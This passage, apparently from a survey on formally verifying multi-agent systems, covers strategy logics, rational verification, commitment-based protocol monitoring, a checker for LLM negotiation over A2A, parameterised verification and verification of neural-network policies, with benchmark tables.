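Here an action that makes no sense in a state has no effect there. The three conditions contain one symbol each, so the strategies have a total complexity of 3. The formula ⟨⟨x, y⟩⟩^≤3 F won is therefore true. It means that x and y can win with strategies of complexity at most 3.

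Such rules are easy to read and implement. They resemble AgentSpeak plans with contexts, run by an interpreter that always takes the first applicable plan. Conditions can also refer to the past, for example with a pattern that matches histories in which y has refused twice.

A negative answer only means that no strategy within the limit works. Malvone also questions whether the total number of symbols is the right measure of complexity. A long list of obvious rules may be easier to follow than one short but obscure condition.

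### What self-interested agents will do

An ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ requires a group to succeed even if all other agents act against it, however much this harms them. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, considers this reasonable for a hospital elevator, which should reach every floor even if a child keeps pressing button 1. The requirement is too strict for a self-driving car, because if all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the safest strategy is to leave the car in the garage.

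Rational verification assumes instead that the other agents pursue their own goals. In Brice's version, we fix one agent's program and check whether it meets its specification in every equilibrium among the others. Some researchers also use the term for checking whether at least one equilibrium has a certain property.

The difference between "some" and "every" matters even in the simple auction where z bids 200 and the other two agents both want x to win, because x wins in some equilibria but not all. If x asks y for money and y gives it, x wins and neither can improve on this. If x stays silent and y keeps its money, z wins, but this is also an equilibrium because neither x nor y gains anything by changing its own action alone.

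The answer also depends on what the agents want. Suppose the programs of x and y always pool their money and bid 250, and z can borrow enough to bid 300. If the item is worth 280 to z, winning at 300 would lose z 20, so a rational z lets x win. If the item is worth 350, z gains 50 by outbidding x. Under ATL, x and y cannot enforce a win in either case. Under rational verification, x wins in the first case and z wins in the second. The seller can rely on the first result only by knowing what the item is worth to z, which z has good reason to conceal.

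The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on the type of goal. Brice shows that the problem is coNP-complete in mean-payoff games, where each agent cares about its long-run average payoff, so a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In energy games, where each agent tries to keep a resource from ever falling below zero, the problem is undecidable. This is a difficulty for verifying auctions, because a budget is such a resource.

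Rational verification can also succeed vacuously. Nash equilibria always exist in mean-payoff games, but some depend on threats that nobody would carry out. A stricter kind, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes these by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, but some mean-payoff games have no such equilibrium. Brice gives an example in which an agent always receives 0, yet the statement "its payoff is greater than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium" is vacuously true because the game has no such equilibrium.

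Brice proposes using strategies that are as close to an equilibrium as possible in the game. In such an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, and the checker uses the smallest ε for which one exists. In the example, that ε is 1, and the statement about the payoff becomes false, as it should be.

### Tools and measured sizes

MCMAS has extensions for Strategy Logic, including MCMAS-SL[1G], which checks one-goal Strategy Logic. Until 2025 no tool handled all of ATL\* directly, so researchers had to use MCMAS-SL[1G]. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli then built ATL\*AS, which reads a variant of MCMAS's input language.

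For infinite runs, the tool converts the question into a parity game between the group and an opponent who controls everyone else. It first translates the LTL goal into an automaton with a number on each state. At each step, the group chooses its joint action and then the opponent chooses the remaining actions. The group wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. This generalises the search for a safe set, because the numbers can also encode goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

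Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared the two tools on a scheduling problem in which several processes compete for one resource. The formula is true if each process can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 3 | 21 | 1.63 s | 3.96 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 s | 4,339 s |
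| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

With six processes, the newer tool is about 2,800 times as fast as MCMAS-SL[1G]. This is partly because it uses a better translation into automata and a faster algorithm for parity games, and partly because MCMAS-SL[1G] handles a more general logic. Both sets of times are for very small systems.

If every run ends after a limited number of steps, the tool can use ordinary finite automata and a search for safe states. In a test with agents that control a counter, it handled more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half by representing sets of states symbolically. A version that stored each state separately needed over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. Formula length limited the tool more than the number of states did. With 19 nested "eventually" conditions, none of the programs that translate formulas into automata could finish, even though the game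 had only about 1,000 states.

The developers also modelled an attack on five servers. Two defenders share a budget for monitoring and repairing servers, and one attacker tries to gain control. The tool searched for the smallest budget that lets the defenders ensure no server remains compromised after ten steps. It found 10, 12 or 14, depending on how the defenders turn signs of an attack into levels of suspicion.

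The tool assumes perfect information, but real defenders cannot see where the attacker is. To compensate, the developers let defenders use certain actions only when their level of suspicion justifies it. The modelled defenders can still choose among the permitted actions using facts that real defenders would not know, so these budgets may be too low in practice.

For natural strategies, the slow part is usually finding a strategy, since checking one is comparatively easy. With five facts, three logical connectives and four actions, a standard upper bound on the number of candidates is about 65,000 for complexity 2 and 8.6 billion for complexity 3. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, therefore use a language model to guess a strategy:

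1. The language model Qwen3-32B receives the game, the group, the goal and the complexity limit, and proposes a list of rules for each member.
2. A program rejects proposals that have the wrong format or refer to actions that do not exist.
3. The model checker VITAMIN tests whether the strategy stays within the limit and achieves the goal whatever the other agents do.
4. If it fails, the language model gets an explanation of the failure and can try again.

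The language model's mistakes don't make the method unsound, because only the checker can accept a strategy. Aruta and colleagues built a collection of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411, with the right outcome in 92 per cent. In 41 cases the language model kept proposing a strategy that the checker rejected, and in 72 it found none although one seemed possible.

The method is incomplete. If the language model finds no strategy, VITAMIN checks whether the group could reach the goal with strategies of any complexity. If it could not, no simple strategy exists either. Otherwise, a simple strategy may or may not exist, so the model may have been correct to find nothing in some of the 72 apparent misses.

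An older tool, NatSTV, searches through all strategies up to the limit and can therefore rule them out.

| Tool | States | Group size | Complexity limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 312.5 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timed out |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

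Raising the limit to 100 gives an exhaustive search far more candidates to examine, but makes it easier for a language model to propose an acceptable one. However, the whole game has to fit into the language model's prompt, so this method can't handle anywhere near the millions of states that symbolic tools can.

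## Systems whose agents differ, are hidden or come and go

A game model lists every agent and everything each agent can do, but the seller in a public auction may have no such list. One company may enter a bidder written in GOAL, another a bidder written in Gwendolen, and a third a bidder whose code is secret, and nobody knows in advance how many bidders will turn up. Mixed languages are the easiest to handle, because a checker can still run all the code. If the code is secret, the seller can check only the messages. If the number of bidders is unknown, the seller can sometimes prove that a small auction behaves like every larger one.

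### Agents in different languages

In *Programming Verifiable Heterogeneous Agent Systems*, Dennis and Fisher built a contract net with three agents, one each written in Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL. Dennis and colleagues report that they spent a week on the SAAPL interpreter and two weeks on the GOAL interpreter, after which it was simple to combine the agents and verify the whole system in AJPF.

This works because the checker, AJPF, requires very little from an agent. *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) describes a common interface in which each language must supply a procedure that runs the agent's reasoning, and others that determine whether the agent believes a given fact, has a given goal, and so on. AJPF only calls these procedures, so it doesn't matter how a language carries out its reasoning cycle.

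The same formula can therefore mean different things for different agents. Suppose two bidders both store the fact that they have been outbid, and both have the rule that an outbid bidder has lost. If the first bidder's language applies such rules when it looks up a belief and the second's only searches the stored facts, "believes it has lost" is true of the first bidder and false of the second. Anyone specifying both agents has to know this.

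The agents also need a shared environment model and an agreed meaning for each message. In the contract net, a "perform" message is a request to act, and a "tell" message gives the receiver a new belief. SAAPL plans cannot react to new beliefs in general, so Dennis and Fisher made each "tell" message post an extra event that a plan can react to. They also added a rule for actions in the environment and let Java schedule the agents. They say the result is not equivalent to the published SAAPL semantics, so the proof covers SAAPL only as this interpreter runs it.

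In theory, a Java-based language without a formal semantics could also use the interface. Dennis and colleagues mention JACK as a candidate, but expect that even small JACK programs might be too slow to verify fully, because JACK's code lacks the atomic sections and other hints that keep AJPF's search small.

### Messages from agents that nobody can inspect

A company may treat its bidder's code as a trade secret, so the seller has to rely on the messages the bidder sends and needs to know what they mean. In the 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined what messages mean in terms of the sender's mental state. For example, an agent that sends "inform p" is supposed to believe p.

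Wooldridge (1998) asked in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* whether an independent observer could determine that an agent obeys such a definition. Even an observer with the code cannot, because FIPA's definitions don't determine which of a program's states count as believing p, the same problem that arose with the old database with a messaging interface. An observer without the code has even less to go on, because a program that stores p and one that sends "inform p" at random can produce the same messages.

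*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) proposes replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. An agent knows p if p is true in every possible state of the system in which the agent's memory and position in its program are the same as now. Suppose an auctioneer sends "the highest bid is 200". It knows this if the highest bid is 200 in every possible state in which its memory and program position are the same as when it sends the message. If a bid of 250 could be waiting unread in its inbox, the auctioneer doesn't know it, and the message breaks the rule that an agent must know what it asserts.

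This makes the semantics verifiable, but only for someone who has the programs. It suits the mixed-language system above but doesn't help the seller dealing with agents whose code is secret.

### Public commitments

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, defined messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid. A debtor makes a commitment to a creditor within a context, which is the group or institution where the commitment applies. When x bids 250 in our auction, x is the debtor, the auctioneer is the creditor, and the auction house is the context.

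Singh kept a place for mental states. Each message also commits the sender to being sincere:

| Message | Commitment about the world | Commitment about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| x informs y that p | p is true | x believes p |
| x promises y that p | p will come true | x intends p to come true |
| x permits y to bring about p | p may come true | x does not intend to prevent p |

An observer can check the middle column against the facts. Checking the right-hand column means working out what the sender believes or intends, which Singh concludes agents in an open system cannot safely do. The sender also makes a commitment to the context that it is entitled to send the message. For example, when x asks y to pool their money, x claims that y has agreed to accept such requests, and the auction house can settle whether y has.

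Designers had usually defined protocols as state machines, which fix only the order of the messages and give their names no meaning. Protocols defined by commitments leave agents more freedom. For example, if x pays before the auctioneer asks for payment, a state machine may report an error even though x has kept all its commitments.

Suppose y's pledge is a promise to transfer money later. Round 2 then looks like this:

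| Message or transfer | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|
| Auctioneer announces round 2 | Auctioneer commits to awarding the item to the highest bidder |
| y sends x a pledge of 150 | y commits to giving x 150 |
| x bids 250 | x commits to paying 250 if it wins |
| Auctioneer awards the item to x | Auctioneer has kept its commitment; x now owes 250 |
| y transfers 150 to x | y has kept its commitment |
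| x pays 250 | x has kept its commitment |

The rule about payment becomes an LTL formula in which every symbol refers to something public:

```
G(won(x, 250) → F (paid(x, 250) ∨ released(x)))
```

The last part allows the auctioneer to release x from the debt, for example because the item is damaged.

### Checking the rules before the auction

A model checker can examine a protocol before any agents exist, by exploring every sequence of messages the rules permit. In the table above, nothing forces y to transfer its money before x bids. The checker would find a run in which y never transfers the money, and x owes 250 but has only 100. The designer could fix this by requiring the transfer to come before the bid.

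The pledge and the auction are two protocols that share the agent x, and each can look sound by itself. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, address the separate problem of combining protocols so that the result respects the commitments. For Singh and Chopra (2009), agents can work together if their commitments are aligned, and they comply if they discharge those commitments. Alignment can fail without any bad faith. If y's pledge gets lost on the network, y considers itself bound, but x does not know that it can count on 150.

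A protocol without faults guarantees nothing about agents that ignore it, so someone also has to watch the messages during the auction.

### Watching the messages

Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, check a run against temporal formulas while it happens. In their example, a fish market auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers yes or no. If exactly one says yes, that bidder gets the fish. If nobody does, the price falls, and if several do, it rises. A "yes" commits the bidder to buying at the announced price.

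Any participant can be the observer, so messages don't have to pass through a central point. But messages can arrive late and out of order, and the observer needs to know whether a "yes" accepted a price of 50 or 40. Each agent therefore counts its own steps and keeps a list of the latest count it knows for every agent. It attaches this list, called a vector clock, to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it updates its own list with any higher counts from the attached one.

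In one run, both bidders refuse a price of 50, and then the first bidder accepts 40. The entries below are for the auctioneer, bidder 1 and bidder 2:

| Message | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Bidder 1 refuses 50 | [1, 2, 0] |
| Bidder 2 refuses 50 | [2, 0, 2] |
| Auctioneer offers 40 to bidder 1 | [5, 2, 2] |
| Bidder 1 accepts | [5, 4, 2] |

No entry in the last clock is lower than in the third, and one is higher, so the acceptance came after the offer of 40. The clocks do not order the two refusals, because each refusal's clock has an entry higher than the matching entry in the other's. An observer therefore cannot tell which refusal came first, but this protocol does not require that information.

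Each participant has only part of the evidence. Suppose bidder 1 says yes and the auctioneer raises the price, as if someone else had also said yes. Bidder 1 cannot tell from its own messages whether anyone did, but the two bidders can find out by comparing their records. Venkatraman and Singh assume that agents do not forge the clocks on their messages, which is a strong assumption about bidders that might cheat.

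A monitor can show that an agent is faulty but never that it is correct, because a bidder that has paid a hundred times may still refuse the next time. The payment formula is a liveness property, so a monitor can detect a violation only if the formula also sets a deadline.

Even when the monitor catches a violation, it cannot determine the motive. Suppose y pledges 150 to x and then bids 150 itself. If x and the auctioneer pool their records, and the auctioneer knows that y has deposited only 150, they can show that y promised the same money twice, but not why. The messages would be the same whether y's interpreter ran its two intentions in an unlucky order or its owner hoped nobody would notice. Similarly, if y kept all its promises only because it knew it was being watched, its messages would be the same as if it would have kept them anyway.

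### Negotiation over A2A and MCP

Agents built on language models now exchange messages through common standards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents can find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. These standards define how messages are sent, but they do not ensure that a negotiation is fair or efficient.

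*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds a checker to A2A. For each kind of negotiation, a file lists the permitted message types and the conditions each message must meet. In bargaining, for example, turn numbers must increase by one and nobody may change the deadline. In a sealed-bid auction, no bid may reach another bidder before the auction closes. Each bid comes with a code computed from the bid and a random number, so the checker can detect a bidder that later reveals a different bid.

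The checker sits between the agents. It forwards valid messages, sends back any that break a firm condition, and forwards suspicious ones with a note. An offer counts as suspicious if it is worse for its sender than the previous offer. Each agent sends its messages through an MCP tool and sees nothing of the other agent except its messages.

In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other valued them the other way round. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, their joint value reaches its maximum of 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The last two columns cover only the trials that ended in agreement.

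| Model | Condition | Agreement | Mean share of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed message types | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed types and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed message types | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
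| Llama 4 Scout | fixed types and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The fixed message types account for most of the improvement. The checker hardly changed the average result, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to the value of an equal split in all three conditions. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checker made results less variable for both models. The difference is large for Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 4 Scout's fall from 6.6 to 5.8 over 30 trials could easily be chance.

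Part of the gap in agreement arises because free text is hard to monitor. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations with Llama 3.1 8B that had apparently failed and found that two had ended in agreement. In one of these, the agent had accepted on the same line as the division of the goods, but the scoring program looked for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. The true agreement rate was therefore about 97 per cent.

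The auction test had three bidders who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding one's true value is therefore never worse than any other bid. A bidder who values the item at 90 gains nothing by bidding 75 and could lose to a rival who bids 80. If it bids 100, it could win and pay 95.

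With both models, the bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the guarantee of a truthful auction does not automatically carry over to language-model agents. But the guarantee is only that bidding truthfully is an agent's best choice, and this holds even when the agent bids untruthfully.

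The researchers also hope that the checker would detect when a company replaces the model behind its agent and the agent starts to negotiate differently. But a bid of 75 from a bidder with a value of 90 is a valid message, so the checker, which has no access to the value, would accept it. The researchers could measure truthfulness only because they had written the values into the prompts. They acknowledge that the checker can also miss manipulation in free text, which can mislead the other agent without breaking any condition in the file.

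In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks, and they reached agreement in only one of 24 trials. Conditions that were supposed to differ had used the same instructions, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before they could finish. They did not measure how much the checker slows a negotiation or pair different models with each other, although companies that negotiate over A2A will often use different models.

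### Two correct agents that block each other

Pairing agents can cause failures that neither agent has alone. In Wooldridge's message language, a sender waits until the receiver is ready to take the message. Suppose x and y want to tell each other their budgets before they pool their money:

```
x:   1. send budget to y    2. receive y's budget    3. finish
y:   1. send budget to x    2. receive x's budget    3. finish
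```

We can verify x in an environment model with a partner that is always ready to send or receive when needed. In that model x always finishes, and by the same argument so does y. But when x and y run together, they deadlock at the first step, because each waits for the other to receive and neither can receive until its own message has gone through.

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines separate proofs without this mistake. For each agent, we prove a guarantee that holds if the agent's surroundings meet an assumption. We then have to prove that the other agents meet that assumption. Checking the twenty bidders one at a time involves 200 states, plus whatever the assumptions add, instead of up to 10²⁰ joint states. Dennis and colleagues used the same idea to verify the searching robot and the lifting robot separately. The hard part is finding an assumption strong enough for one agent's proof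 and weak enough for the other agents to satisfy.

For x and y, the two guarantees are:

```
x:   F receive_y → F receive_x
y:   F receive_x → F receive_y
```

Concluding from these formulas that both agents eventually receive would be circular, because both formulas are vacuously true if neither agent ever receives.

Swapping y's first two steps breaks the circle. y is then ready to receive from the start, whatever x does later. Since x begins by sending, y receives. The first formula implies that x receives too, and both agents finish.

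Circular arguments can be sound for safety properties. Suppose each bidder guarantees to stay within its spending limit as long as the other has done so up to that point. If one or both ever overspent, there would be a first moment when this happened. Neither would have overspent before then, so the guarantees rule it out. A liveness property has no first moment of failure, which is why x and y can wait forever without either breaking its guarantee.

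### Any number of bidders

A property proved for three bidders may not hold for four. Suppose the auctioneer's program has room for only three bids, so a fourth overwrites the first. Every check with up to three bidders succeeds, but with four, the program loses the highest bid if it came first.

Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every number of agents at once. Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can do this in general. One way to see why is to let each agent store one cell of a Turing machine's tape. A system of n agents can then simulate the machine until the machine needs more than n cells. The machine halts if and only if the system reaches a "halted" state for some n, so an algorithm that could decide whether such an n exists would solve the halting problem.

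Some systems have a cutoff, which *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* defines as the number of components that one has to analyse to draw conclusions about a given specification for any number of components. For example, each bidder in an auction might be idle, bidding or out. An idle bidder may start bidding at any time, but a bidder may drop out only while at least one other is still bidding, and bidders act one at a time. We want to prove that if anyone has dropped out, someone is still bidding.

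Checking the auction with two bidders is enough to cover larger auctions. In a larger auction, whenever a bidder drops out, some other bidder is still bidding. If we remove everyone else, these two can still reach the same position and take the same step, so the two-bidder check has already covered it. Any error found with two bidders also exists in every larger auction, because the additional bidders can stay idle. For example, if bidders could act at the same moment, two could see each other bidding and both drop out, leaving nobody, and the two-bidder check would find this error.

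Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) defined a class of systems, and a logic of time and knowledge, for which they could establish such cutoffs. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) assigns agents roles and gives cutoff procedures for three classes of system, which differ in how agents interact with each other and with the environment. The method needs a known template for each role. In an auction, the number of bidders can be unknown, but every bidder has to run a program that the verifier has examined. The method therefore does not cover a public auction that admits secret code, even if it has few bidders.

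A template with a finite number of states also cannot describe a bidder whose money can be any whole number. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, therefore combine cutoffs with a method that replaces unlimited values with a few true-or-false statements about them. For a bidder, one such statement might be "the bid is at most the budget". They demonstrate the combination on a controller that regulates an unlimited number of trains. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend parameterised models to agents that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

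### Bidders that join and leave

In all these systems the number of agents is unknown but stays the same throughout a run. In an online auction, bidders may arrive and leave during the auction, and a property that holds when the number of bidders is fixed can then fail.

Suppose each bidder asks one question and the auctioneer always answers the newest question first. With any fixed number of bidders, the new questions eventually run out and everyone gets an answer. If new bidders keep arriving, the first bidder may wait forever. Checking any fixed number of bidders cannot reveal this failure, so a cutoff for fixed numbers would not help.

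Agents that leave can also cause problems. If x asks y to pool their money and y leaves before answering, x may wait for a reply that never comes. The designer can add a time limit to x's plan or have the auction house tell the remaining bidders when someone leaves.

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues formally modelled such open systems, in which any number of agents can join during a run. They proved that verification is undecidable here too. For one class of open systems they found a procedure that always gives an answer, and for another a procedure that only sometimes does. Their open-source toolkit, MCMAS-OP, implements both. A seller whose auction falls outside these classes can limit the number of bidders present at once and let in a new one only when another leaves. This keeps each state of the auction finite, but the first bidder can still wait forever unless the auctioneer also answers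 questions in the order they arrive.

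## Agents that follow learned policies

Developers may train a bidder's neural network on simulated auctions instead of writing plans. A checker then has no plans to examine, even if the company publishes all the bidder's code. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, such as its profit, and a training program adjusts the agent to earn more reward. The result is a learned policy, a mapping from observations to actions.

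The code that runs such a policy is short because every unit of the network does nearly the same thing. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The network's behaviour depends mainly on these weights. A small network with 10 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,800 weights, and none corresponds to a reason such as "round 2 is open". A specification can therefore refer to the network's inputs and outputs, but not to beliefs or goals.

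### One unit as linear constraints

The most common of these simple functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). Suppose training has produced a policy with a single ReLU for bidder y, who has 150. If r is the highest rival bid so far, the policy is

h = ReLU(140 − r), bid = 150 − h

If r is 100, h is 40 and y is 110. If r is 140 or more, h is 0 and y is 150. So the agent bids 10 more than its rival, up to a maximum of 150.

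A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a yes/no variable can choose between them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give exact constraints for this. If r lies between 0 and 200, then u = 140 − r lies between −60 and 140, and the constraints are:

```
h ≥ u        h ≤ u + 60(1 − a)
h ≥ 0        h ≤ 140a              a is 0 or 1
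```

The constraints force h to equal u when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. To prove that the bid never exceeds 150, we have a solver search for values that satisfy all the constraints and make the bid exceed 150. A bid above 150 would require h to be negative, which the constraints rule out, so no such values exist.

Some units, which Tjeng and colleagues call stable, don't need the yes/no variable. For example, if we know that r is at most 100, u is always positive and h equals u. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cases. The problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

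Verification can often avoid the worst case in practice. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were stable for the inputs being checked. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they checked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the answer. They found such a change for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

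### Calculating with ranges

Bound propagation is faster than solving exact constraints. It starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. For y's policy, r between 0 and 200 gives h between 0 and 140, and so a bid between 10 and 150. This bid range is enough to prove that y stays within its budget.

The same calculation can't prove that the bid y is higher than the rival bid r whenever r is below 150. It shows only that y is at least 10 and r is less than 150, because it doesn't track how y depends on r. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If r is at most 140, the unit is active and y is exactly r + 10. If r is between 140 and 150, y is 150. In both cases, y is higher than r.

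This combination of ranges and splitting is called branch and bound. It can also take exponentially many splits, but graphics processors can handle many cases at once. Modern tools also use linear formulas as bounds instead of plain ranges, so they lose less information about how values depend on each other. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen competing tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so guessing would have lowered a tool's score on average.

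The competition also exposed a problem with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, while many verification tools reason about exact real numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the result no longer counted against tools that had proved the property.

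### From one decision to a whole run

These methods check a single decision. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose policy must never choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given error range. This check requires no model of the environment. But a policy that passes it at every step can still cause a collision, because small errors can add up over a long run.

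To check a whole run, a tool has to combine the network with equations for the environment. It starts with a box containing all possible initial states, calculates a box containing every state possible one step later, and repeats this for each step. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe through the last step calculated.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply branch and bound to the network and the equations together. They compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 standard problems in which one network controls one machine. These are some of the times in seconds:

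| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | not supported | 265.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | not supported | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | not supported | no result |

OvertPoly uses yes/no variables, as in the exact encoding above. CLIPPER was faster on every problem that both tools support. Akinwande and colleagues count ten of the 12 problems as solved, but in four of these the property is false and CLIPPER only calculated the boxes. It proved six of the eight true properties. None of the tools could handle the quadrotor or a spacecraft docking problem.

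Boxes also fit some movements poorly. If the set of possible states rotates with the vehicle, an upright box around it includes many states that cannot occur, and the excess grows with each step. CORA uses more flexible shapes, which probably explains why it is faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. The comparison replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, so the proofs do not rule out a collision between two steps.

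### Several agents with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify systems of several agents, each with its own neural network. Each agent observes part of the environment and may have a memory, in the form of a recurrent network that reuses some of its results at the next step. The environment can respond to the agents' actions in more than one way, and a property must hold for every possible response.

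They illustrate the difficulty with a tiny recurrent network. At each step it receives two new inputs, p and q, between 0 and 1. Its output v also serves as its memory and starts at 0:

```
d    = ReLU(q − p)
s    = ReLU(p + q)
v(t) = ReLU(d − s + v(t−1))
```

Suppose we want to prove that v is at most 2. With plain ranges, d lies between 0 and 1 and s between 0 and 2, so d − s is at most 1. This makes v(1) at most 1, v(2) at most 2 and v(3) at most 3. Bound propagation therefore proves the property at step 2 but not at step 3.

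The upper bound assumes that d is 1 while s is 0, which cannot happen because both depend on the same p and q. Since p + q is never negative, s equals p + q. If q is at least p, then d − s equals −2p. Otherwise, d is 0 and d − s equals −(p + q). Neither value is ever positive, so v always stays at 0.

Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods. They try bound propagation first and use exact constraints if it fails. The ranges from the first stage still help in the second, because they show which units are stable. In the example, s is stable, so it needs no yes/no variable.

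This approach can in principle settle every property with a time limit, such as "v is at most 2 at step 3", for networks and environments made of linear pieces. The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of steps, but each step adds yes/no variables, so the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable. A recurrent network can simulate any computer program if its numbers can have unlimited digits, because it can store the program's data in those digits. A method that could always decide whether the network's output eventually exceeds a given value would therefore solve the halting problem. Akintunde and colleagues published a similar result for agents without memory, but Hosseini and colleagues found a mistake in it. The original proof used ReLUs to build a function with a sudden jump, which is impossible because ReLUs are continuous.

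Three partial methods can still settle some properties without a time limit:

- Unrolling is a form of bounded model checking. It proves "eventually" if every run reaches the goal within the bound, and refutes "always" if it finds a violation.
- Loop search refutes "eventually" by finding a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal.
- Invariants prove "always". An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step makes false, like c ≤ m in the proof about the bidder's budget. For the small network, "v = 0" is an invariant, and it proves that v never exceeds 2.

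A loop requires a state to repeat within a single run. The published algorithm tests only whether the same state can occur after two different numbers of steps, possibly in different runs. For example, a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 at each step can be at 1 at the start or after one step, but it never loops. The search's reports of loops are therefore reliable only if the implementation makes the stricter test.

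### How far these checks reach

Akintunde and colleagues did much of the early work on neural agents. In 2019 they verified a single recurrent agent by unrolling its network, which means copying it once per time step to form one large network without memory. In 2020 they verified several agents at once, but only agents without memory. In 2023 Hosseini and Lomuscio replaced the copying with a direct encoding of the recurrent network.

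Hosseini and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 methods with their own on a simulated moon lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The question was whether the lander tilts by less than 6 degrees at a given step. The table shows the times in seconds, with a limit of 10,000:

| Step | Unrolling (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | Ranges and direct encoding (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
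| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timed out | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

They say their method is about an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method at later steps, but at step 10 it is only about four times as fast. The speedup is much larger at the first few steps, where bound propagation alone is often enough to answer the question.

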